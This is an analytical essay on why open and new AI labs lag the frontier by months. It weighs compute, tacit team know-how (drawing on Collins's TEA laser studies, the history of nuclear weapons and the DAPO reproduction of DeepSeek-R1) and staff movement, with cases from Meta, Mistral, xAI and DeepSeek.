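
### The evidence since R1

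If the gain was a one-time event, catching up should have become harder once the leading labs put a lot of compute into RL. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and trained it with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 147.3 for o3, a difference well within the margin of error. But it came out almost a year after o3 was announced, whereas DeepSeek had needed only 130 days to catch up with o1.

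DeepSeek attributes part of its remaining gap to a lack of compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the model as comparable to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but behind the leading closed models in breadth of world knowledge, "due to fewer total training FLOPs", which the company planned to fix with more pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the next model led open models on general knowledge but still trailed the leading closed models on tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. The larger version of V4 also did much better on knowledge than the smaller one, as DeepSeek had expected, because models with more parameters retain more. DeepSeek may prefer to blame its chips rather than its engineers, but the pattern is the same as the one between R1 and o1.

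RL may not give the richer labs a lasting advantage, though. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that increasing RL compute 10,000-fold improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times more compute when it answers. Labs could make such large increases only because they started from almost nothing. This supports the idea of a one-time gain, but it also means a lab with ten times the RL budget of another gets a fairly small lead from it.

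The strongest evidence against a simple compute view is that open models have done well with small training runs. The compute figures below are Epoch AI's, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Earlier closed model | Index score | Later open model | Index score | Days later | Compute ratio, closed to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 142.2 | 93 | 8 |
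| Grok 4 | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 202 | 86 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 173 | 11 |

Grok 4 is an extreme case, since Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. But in the other two rows, a follower also matched or nearly matched the leader within six months, using roughly a tenth of the compute. Other companies with plenty of compute have fallen behind too.

A simple calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose that a follower always knows everything the leader knows and has a tenth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, though the margin of error runs from 1 to 10. If the follower's compute stays constant, it will reach the leader's present score when efficiency has improved tenfold, after

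12 × log 10 / log 4 ≈ 20 months

or about 17 months if the yearly factor is 5. If its compute also grows fourfold a year, in line with the frontier, the wait drops to 9 or 10 months.

The second figure is close to the lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks. But the leading open models didn't follow that path in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, from R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K2.5 a year later, were each trained with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With compute nearly constant, the lag should have been well over a year. Even if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the top of the error range, the lag should have been 12 months. Nearly all the measured averages are shorter. The open developers must have improved efficiency faster than the field as a whole, learned from stronger models' outputs, or got test scores that overstate their models'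 abilities.

The evidence since 2025 therefore favours a weaker version of the compute view. More compute still gives models broader knowledge and probably accounts for most advances at the frontier, and no follower has matched o3 as quickly as R1 matched o1. But a capable follower with a tenth of the training compute has usually been only months behind, although the difference in compute alone would have put it more than a year behind.

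Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If compute sets the lag, the lag should grow unless the open developers' budgets rise just as fast. The lags measured in 2026 may not be enough to test this, because much of that year's spending may only show up in later models.

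## The view that know-how lies in the practice of teams

The third view is that know-how lies in what particular teams have learned by doing the work, such as which settings matter, what a failing run looks like, and which of a dozen possible causes to check first. On this view, that experience explains why Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about a tenth of the training compute, while other companies with plenty of chips fell behind. Published ideas can't easily explain the difference, because everybody could read the same papers. If the view is right, a group with only a paper and a cluster would still have a lot to learn, and would learn it fastest from people who had already succeeded.

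The best evidence for this view is older than language models. It comes from studies of physicists trying to copy each other's machines.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Cycling is the usual example. Most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they do it, and children don't learn to ride from written instructions.

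Polanyi also used the idea politically, as Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. He feared that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had endangered the freedom of science, and he opposed people in Britain who wanted the state to plan research. If much of a scientist's knowledge is personal, officials can't possess it and are badly placed to direct the work. Polanyi therefore had a political reason to believe that much of science can't be put into words. Estimating how much requires evidence from cases where people tried to work only from what had been put into words.

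### Seven laboratories and a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. At high pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc, but the laser needs an even discharge. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. So money and hardware were not the main obstacles to copying it.

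*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how the skill of building the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each of them who else was doing it, then looked for others through a questionnaire to every physics department, grant applications and citations, and found none. He interviewed members of all seven and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser made a good test because it either works or it doesn't, so he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the know-how.

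Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Two people described trying to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

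Some of this was secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about.

But the laboratories with working lasers often didn't know what made them work. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

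Collins gives another example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, but the lead to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

The need to keep that lead short is a slightly odd example of knowledge that can't be put into words, because it is easy to state. Much of what the British laboratories lacked seems to have been of this kind, and could have gone into a paper if anybody had realised that it mattered. Until somebody realises that, the follower is no better off than if the knowledge were impossible to state.

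Collins chose a new, experimental field partly because tacit skill would be easy to see there, and he warns that it is not typical of science. He doesn't claim that building the laser from publications was impossible, since someone could have reinvented it without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory came close to doing so, and were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Later publications were better. One gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that planned to follow it telephoned the authors first and changed the electrode material as a result.

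Delays of this kind can be much longer than any in AI. Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the measurement until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

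### Building a bomb from a description

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments gave the followers almost unlimited support. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing them depends on skills that documents don't capture. If the designers died without training successors, later generations would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even if they still had the physics textbooks.

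The physicists who built the first atomic bomb expected the design work to be easy. In 1942 the plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for six theoretical physicists and twelve experimentalists, plus assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them solving engineering problems that nobody had foreseen, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

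Four decades later, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on judgement. The account in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews he and Spinardi conducted with nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. The interviewees said that a prediction within 25% of a bomb's measured yield was pretty good, and that experienced designers had a feel for when to trust the programs. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write the knowledge down in a secret textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

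These people had an interest in saying so. Some of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that their judgement could not be written down was an argument for letting them keep testing. MacKenzie acknowledges this and turns to the historical record, which is less open to the objection.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it, and again took longer than the original project, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). But missing skill doesn't explain all of either delay. The Soviet Union, for example, had to build a plutonium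 industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had fewer such problems. It opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two bombs fizzled in 1953, one so badly that it left its tower standing, and it had no successful test until 1955. But Livermore had chosen new designs, so even this is not a clear case of a failed copy.

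The record also contains some evidence against this view. Five other countries had tested a nuclear device by the mid-1990s, and each country's first test seems to have worked, although most of them had little contact with earlier teams. MacKenzie concedes that a follower knows roughly how hard the task is and can bring skills from neighbouring fields such as civil nuclear power. DeepSeek had similar advantages in late 2024, since o1 had shown what was possible and DeepSeek had plenty of experience training its own models.

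Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but that the programme will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. If AI is similar, outsiders without a lab's practical experience should still match its results, only later. This view is compatible with a lag of either several months or several years.

### What a group can know

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins argued in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that a skilled group can know something that none of its members knows. He studied navigation on an American naval ship. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship took bearings on landmarks, one sailor wrote them down, and another drew them as lines on a chart to find the ship's position. The team could locate the ship every few minutes, although no member did the whole job.

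When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the team had to do extra arithmetic for every bearing. After many attempts, its members settled into an efficient way of sharing the work. Nobody had planned it, and each member mostly adjusted to what the others were doing. A written account of each person's duties might not have captured how the team did this.

The weapons designers described a similar practice on a larger scale. Individuals proposed designs, but none went into production without intensive review, and senior designers checked how younger designers interpreted simulations and tests.

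AI teams also divide their work. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists what its core contributors did. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding final answers alone makes long reasoning emerge. Six others built the software for the RL runs and dealt with instability in large-scale training.

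This is not yet evidence for Hutchins's stronger claim, because each of these people could perhaps have written down their own part. Evidence for it would be a case where every member of a team explained their work fully and a competent outside group still couldn't reproduce the result. No public case in AI seems to come close to that. The best available test is an outside team's attempt to follow the R1 paper.

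### Seventeen missing points

In the R1 paper, DeepSeek also reports applying the simple version of its method, RL with no worked examples, to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024. Anyone with enough chips could download the same base model and try to match that score.

Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *DAPO* and got 30%. They worked at ByteDance (TikTok's Chinese owner), Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They then found several faults in their training and fixed them one after another. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

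| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving out answers that ran over the length limit | 36% |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dropping questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47% |

The first fault was in how overlong answers were scored. Training has to cut off answers at some maximum length, and a cut-off answer normally counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and the model was about to finish. Penalizing such answers discourages sound reasoning. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update added six points.

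The second fault was that, early in training, the model's 16 answers to some questions became nearly identical. The model stopped trying new approaches, and there was little difference between answers for RL to reinforce. The team traced this to clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model.

For each token, clipping compares the model's current probability with the probability when it wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 0.2, training stops pushing a token up once its probability is 1.2 times the old one. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to

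0.01 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.012

before the model writes a new batch. A token with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1.08, which is more than certainty, so the limit doesn't restrain it at all. Clipping therefore holds back mainly the unusual choices that might lead somewhere new. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28, which lets the rare token reach 0.0128.

That small difference compounds. A token whose probability rose by the maximum in every batch would need 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The team left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero and make the answers less varied again.

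The third change brought back some pressure against rambling. It replaced a sudden penalty at the length limit with a gradual one. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens have no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows steadily, reaching 1 at the cut-off of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, earns 0.5.

The fourth fault was that GRPO averages first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learns too little from good long reasoning and gets too little correction when a long answer turns into repetition or gibberish. Giving every token the same weight added only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable.

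The last change added the most. In GRPO, a question contributes nothing to the update when all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, and as the model improves, it gets every answer right on more questions. If that happens on 200 of the 512 questions in a batch, at most 312 contribute to the update, which becomes noisier. The team therefore kept generating answers until the batch was full of questions with mixed results. This required more answers but fewer training steps, so the total time hardly changed.

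The table shows that the changes worked in combination, but it doesn't reliably show how much each one matters. The last change might have added less if the team had made it first. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a gain of one point is less than a third of a problem. The team averaged scores over 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces random variation in testing, but a repeat of the training run could still have scored a few points higher or lower.

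The team also made choices that don't appear in the table, such as dropping GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model and rewriting its questions so that every answer was a whole number. One problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. The rewritten version says the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. A program can check 19 without misreading it, but it may mark a correct formula wrong because the model wrote it differently.

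### Withheld, overlooked or tacit

Something important that is missing from a paper may be tacit knowledge or an unreported detail. The authors either withheld such a detail on purpose or overlooked it, perhaps because they thought it obvious or never tried the setting that outsiders would use.

The clipping limit was clearly not tacit knowledge, since people at DeepSeek had discussed and tested it and could express it as a number. In January 2025 the R1 paper printed the formula with the limit as the symbol ε, but gave no value. The revised version, which came out after *DAPO*, gives the value as 10 and calls the setting crucial. It also credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large limit, and Gou and two colleagues with showing how much it mattered.

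It is harder to say whether DeepSeek withheld the value. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that DeepSeek and OpenAI "concealed" key details, and in their introduction that the recipe is "hidden". But they also say, more cautiously, that details "may have been omitted" from the R1 paper. DeepSeek later published the value, which a company guarding a trade secret would be less likely to do. It may have just wanted to publish the first paper quickly.

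Both teams loosened the usual setting, but DeepSeek's limit of 10 is very different from the ByteDance team's repair. It lets a token's probability rise to 11 times its old value, so one at 0.01 can reach 0.11 in a single batch and pass 0.5 in two. The formula puts the lower limit at 1 − 10 = −9, and a probability can't fall below zero, so DeepSeek in effect had no lower limit. Yu and colleagues thought it important to keep one. DeepSeek reports the value of 10 for R1 itself, so it may not have used that value in the 32-billion-parameter run that scored 47%.

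*DAPO* therefore doesn't identify what was missing from the R1 paper. The 17-point gap may have come from the clipping limit, the training questions, the length limit or something else. But the paper does show that a team could close the gap with changes that fit into a few formulas. It is dated 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1's release, and its acknowledgements thank only colleagues at ByteDance. The team did better than DeepSeek's run in half as many training steps. If the R1 recipe had depended on tacit knowledge that only DeepSeek had, the team should have failed, like the laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser from articles.

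This is good evidence that the missing pieces were unreported details, or at least that explicit substitutes existed for them. It is weaker evidence about the skill needed to find those substitutes. Yu and colleagues write that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences over an RL run, and that careful predictions about a change often turn out wrong. They watched several curves during training, including the length of the answers and how varied they were. A rising reward was little help, because the final reward on the training questions often had little to do with accuracy on new ones. The paper reports the solution, but somebody first had to look at these curves and suspect the upper clipping limit in particular, and readers learn only some of that skill from the paper.

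Defenders of the practice view can also point to the team's experience. Six people worked on the algorithm and 18 on the infrastructure. At least five of them had helped to write verl, the open-source software the project used for training, and five had recently published a study of why another RL algorithm, PPO, collapses on long reasoning. ByteDance could also supply the chips. The team took only 56 days partly because its members had been acquiring the relevant skill for much longer. A university group with the same paper might have stopped at 30% and concluded that the method was overrated.

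This reply seems right, but it changes what the view claims. The team's skill was in RL for language models generally, and none of it had to come from DeepSeek. Such know-how gives experienced developers an advantage over beginners, but not a lasting lead over each other. The practice view needs something more to explain why a particular frontier lab stays ahead, such as skills that only that lab's people have had the chance to learn.

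There is little evidence on how less experienced groups fared. Yu and colleagues write that others had similar problems reproducing DeepSeek's results, and cite seven papers. But at least two of those papers date from 2024, before R1 came out, so they can't be failed attempts to reproduce it.

### When practice becomes a recipe

Tacit knowledge doesn't always stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, and today a laboratory needs only someone trained to use one.

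RL for reasoning seems to have started moving in the same direction within months. Yu and colleagues released their code and training questions with their paper, so the next group could start from a system that worked. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also published in March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues independently identified the fault in GRPO's averaging and showed that it encourages long wrong answers. The fault was probably not very hard to find, since two groups found it in the same month.

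In October 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues went further in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL recipes, and fitted curves that predict a long run's results from its early stages. Recipes differed in the best score they could reach, but many details, including how to average over tokens, mainly affected how much compute a model needed to get there. A follower who gets one of those details wrong will often use more compute than necessary but still succeed. The study also published measurements for some choices that had relied on judgement, though few universities could have paid for the experiments.

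Software should generally be easier to pass on than a laser. A laser's behaviour can depend on the length of an electrical lead that no document mentions, whereas code and logs record most of what happens in a training run, so publishing them can leave little about that run tacit. It is harder to record how a team chooses what to try next or keeps very large runs stable. *DAPO* was only a partial test of this, because it covered only mathematics and used Qwen2.5-32B, a model about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-V3. V3 also uses only some of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek credits Daya Guo with work on keeping RL stable in models of that type. Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its parameters for every token, so the ByteDance team did not have to solve that problem.

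## Whether know-how moves with people or stays in institutions

A lab that can't get a rival's methods from papers can try to hire the people who use them. If a few such hires bring a weak developer up to the frontier, those people brought the know-how with them. If a developer has money, chips and experienced staff but still falls behind, it probably lacks something that belongs to an organisation, such as good shared software, a sound way of choosing between experiments, or people who are used to working together.

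AI researchers change employers often, and California, where most of the leading American labs are, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Epoch AI thinks that know-how also spreads between neighbouring firms, which would help the labs around San Francisco most. Outsiders see little of this. In September 2024, for example, a new hire could have told a lab to drop tree search and reward only correct answers without anyone outside knowing. So outsiders can mainly study cases where many people moved at once, either to found a new lab or to rebuild an old one.

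### Labs founded by experienced researchers

Former OpenAI staff, including Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in early 2021. A DeepMind researcher and two Meta researchers who had worked on LLaMA founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. Elon Musk announced xAI that July, with a team drawn largely from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

The table lists each lab's first model to score within four points of the best model at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Four points is about the margin of error on a typical score.

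| Lab | First near-frontier model | Months after founding | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Best score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | about 37 | no estimate | 127.0 | 126.0 (GPT-4) |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 15 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 127.6 | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 19 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.2 | 142.8 (o1) |

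The figure for xAI may be too high. xAI released its previous model, Grok-2, in August 2024, but Epoch AI has a score only for the December 2024 update. The update scored 130.8, which was far behind o1 but level with the best model of August 2024. If the original Grok-2 was nearly as good as the update, xAI needed only 13 months to catch up.

These times are all longer than most replication lags, because a new lab has to raise money, get chips and write its software before it can train anything. Anthropic took about twice as long as Mistral and xAI, which started after ChatGPT's success, when investors were much keener on language models and more of the methods were public. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference, since Anthropic's founders had just built GPT-3.

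Mistral's first model is the best evidence that a few people can carry valuable know-how. In September 2023, five months after its founding, the company released Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and scores 111.4. Meta's Llama 2 models, released in July, score 98.0 with 7 billion parameters, 105.3 with 13 billion and 113.1 with 70 billion. So a small company with two of LLaMA's authors had come close to Meta's best model at a tenth of the size. But Mistral didn't say how much text it trained the model on, and longer training can make up for a model's small size, so some of the advantage may have come from compute.

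The advantage had gone by May 2025, when Mistral Medium 3 scored 135.4, nearly 12 points below OpenAI's o3, although the same founders still ran the company. Either the know-how they had brought with them was out of date by then, or they couldn't afford enough chips to use it.

The newest case is Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced in February 2025. Her co-founders included John Schulman, who had led the invention of the RL algorithm PPO. Ghaffary (2026) reported the release of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, 17 months later. According to NeuronFeed, Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies

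6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gives it 41 points on the company's Intelligence Index. The best model that week had 60.

Inkling was therefore well behind the frontier, but Thinking Machines wasn't trying to lead. It had designed the model for customers to adapt, and Willison quotes its statement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of training used data generated by rivals' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

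The labs that these people left continued to build strong models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful of irreplaceable individuals hold a lab's know-how. OpenAI released GPT-4 two years after losing Anthropic's founders, and Anthropic's Claude 2, released four months after GPT-4, was still more than six points behind it. Meta lost two researchers who had worked on LLaMA to Mistral and came close to the frontier with Llama 3.1 405B the next year. People who leave take their knowledge with them, but enough colleagues who know the same things usually remain.

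### Meta before and after its hiring

Meta is the best case for comparing the same company before and after it hired many outside researchers. The last column of the table shows how many days earlier a rival's closed model had first scored at least as high on Epoch AI's index.

| Meta's model | Released | Score | Best score at the time | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | 130.0 | 33 |
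| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.1 | 145.1 | 205 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 157.7 | 62 |

Llama 4 was an embarrassment for Meta. Critics alleged that Meta had trained the model on test questions, which a Meta AI executive at the time called "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026). The model was weak mainly because it was not a reasoning model, although DeepSeek had published its recipe for the R1 reasoning model 75 days earlier. GPT-4.5, the best model of the time without long reasoning, scored 137.7, so the lack of reasoning could explain more than half of Llama 4 Maverick's 12-point deficit.

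A shortage of chips can't have been the reason. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Maverick, about a seventeenth of what it had used for Llama 3.1 405B. Maverick scored the same as DeepSeek-V3 on two-thirds of the compute, so it wasn't badly inefficient either. This comparison flatters Meta somewhat, because the estimate seems to leave out a much larger model that Meta trained alongside the Llama 4 models to teach them. Meta could also read the same papers as everybody else, but it had been slow to build a reasoning model.

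In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the unit. The recruits from OpenAI included Trapit Bansal and Shengjia Zhao, who had both worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

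About nine months later, the unit released Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it 52 points, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Maverick scored 18 on its release. Some of that jump comes from adding reasoning. Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public, so Meta was further behind the true frontier than either index implies.

Muse Spark's results were uneven. It did well on hard science questions and on images but poorly on agentic work. On a test of office tasks it had an Elo rating of 1427, compared with 1676 for GPT-5.4. On the usual Elo scale, a judge comparing the two models' work would prefer Muse Spark's with a probability of

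1 / (1 + 10^((1676 − 1427)/400)) ≈ 19%

We would expect this pattern if the recruits brought what their old labs knew in mid-2025, before agents became the main area of competition. But this explanation is speculative, because other developers that are catching up also struggle with agentic work. Meta improved quickly afterwards. On a revised version of the test, its rating rose from 1371 to 1631 between its July and August models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

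Meta's position since then depends on the test. In August its best model scored 54 on the Intelligence Index and the leader scored 61. In October it released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Later that month Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or withheld answers. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new version, and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists the ordinary Muse Wonder at 44. The two comparisons involve different Meta models, so they don't show how much Meta's standing depends on public tests.

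### Hires, chips or a new organisation

Meta changed its staff, its organisation and its computing power in the same year, which makes it hard to say which change produced Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture, data or methods, so outsiders can't work out how much compute it took.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* offers one clue. The company says it rebuilt its training methods over nine months and can now reach Maverick's level of capability with less than a tenth of the compute. If that is right, better methods did much of the work. But compute efficiency was improving by an estimated factor of 4 to 5 a year across the field, so an average developer would have made most of this gain between April 2025 and April 2026 anyway. The part specific to Meta is then only about

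10 / 4.5 ≈ 2.2

Meta also based its estimate on small models, and it had just spent billions on the people whose work it was describing.

Compute probably mattered more for the later models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company trained them in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and credits their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to "larger, stronger base models".

Llama 4 fell short despite Meta's money and chips, so the change in people or organisation very likely mattered for Muse Spark. After changing both, Meta cut its lag from 205 days to 62 in a year. That counts against the idea that OpenAI or Anthropic has institutional know-how that no outsider can acquire. It doesn't show that a few individuals would have been enough, because Meta hired many people at once and built a new organisation around them. An internal team might also have closed much of the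 gap by following the R1 paper, which several Chinese companies did without any such hiring.

### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek appears to have built its know-how without hiring from the frontier labs. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people who wrote the company's five main papers, from its first language model in January 2024 to R1. Zegart and Johnston found publication records for 211 of the 223 authors and past employers or universities for 201.

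Of these 201 people, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. The list of 65 American institutions includes Google but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. This supports one premise of the argument from R1's short lag, that nobody brought the method over from the original team.

The study also found a stable core of 31 people who worked on all five papers. The four core contributors to a programming model in June 2024 were also core contributors to R1, so they had worked together for some time before R1. This fits the view that teams build know-how by working together, though it doesn't show whether any one of the 31 could have taken that know-how elsewhere.

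Zegart and Johnston reject the popular story that DeepSeek's researchers were beginners. The median member of the core group had 501 citations, while the median for OpenAI's o1 report was 338. But this compares DeepSeek's most involved people with everyone OpenAI credited. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, and OpenAI's authors had about four times as many citations on average. Citations are also a poor measure of engineering skill, and the sample wasn't limited to engineers. The V3 report has 197 authors, of whom 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business or compliance.

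The career records have errors too. Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, a database that matches publications to people largely by name, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The American affiliations include a children's hospital, several drug companies and ORCID, the organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers. Peiyi Wang, one of R1's core contributors, is listed as having stayed in the United States, at Boston College. OpenAlex has probably merged some of these people with namesakes, which can give them foreign experience they never had. The share trained entirely in China may therefore be higher than the study reports. But a job or internship that led to no publication wouldn't appear in the records.

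This sample doesn't establish the study's broader claim that the United States fails to keep the Chinese researchers it trains. The US-trained researchers among DeepSeek's authors will mostly be people who returned to China, because those who stayed in America work for other employers. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

DeepSeek and xAI both began in mid-2023. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.9 after 18 months, and xAI's Grok 3 scored 139.2 after 19 months but used a hundred times as much training compute. DeepSeek had a head start because the hedge fund it grew out of already owned a large cluster of chips. Still, xAI's founders had worked at leading AI labs, and their experience didn't help xAI reach a similar score any sooner than DeepSeek.

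### Rich companies that trail

Moonshot has far less compute than its American rivals, but by July 2026 it had passed two of the richest, xAI and Meta. Its Kimi K3 scored 57 in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), compared with 54 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 51 for Meta's model of that month. Amazon also trails Moonshot. Its open model Ergo had a lag of 175 days on release, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

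Wealthy labs also differ in how well they use their chips. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and beat it, with what Epoch AI speculatively estimates was about an eighth of the training compute. Chips and experienced staff are evidently not enough, and the way a company works seems the natural explanation for the difference.

The Chinese half of this comparison is weaker evidence, because open developers' models do better on public tests than on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private material in October, the gap between the best closed and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version, still ahead of the ordinary Muse Wonder but by only two points. Moonshot may also have saved effort by training on stronger models' outputs, which would make its own methods look more efficient than they are.

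### What would tell the two apart

There are about half a dozen of these cases, and in each one several things changed at once. Famous researchers attract investors, so the labs with the most experienced founders also tend to get more chips. New labs that never released a model have no score, which makes starting a lab look easier than it is. Most accounts of why a lab succeeded come from the lab itself.

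A cleaner test would follow one specialist who joins an established lab while its budget and organisation stay the same. If the know-how is individual, the lab should soon improve in the specialist's field and much less elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab trails the frontier by 8 points in mathematics and 6 in programming when it hires an expert in RL for mathematics. Six months later the gaps are 3 and 5. Programming shows how much the lab was catching up anyway, so the estimated effect of the hire is

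(8 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 4 points

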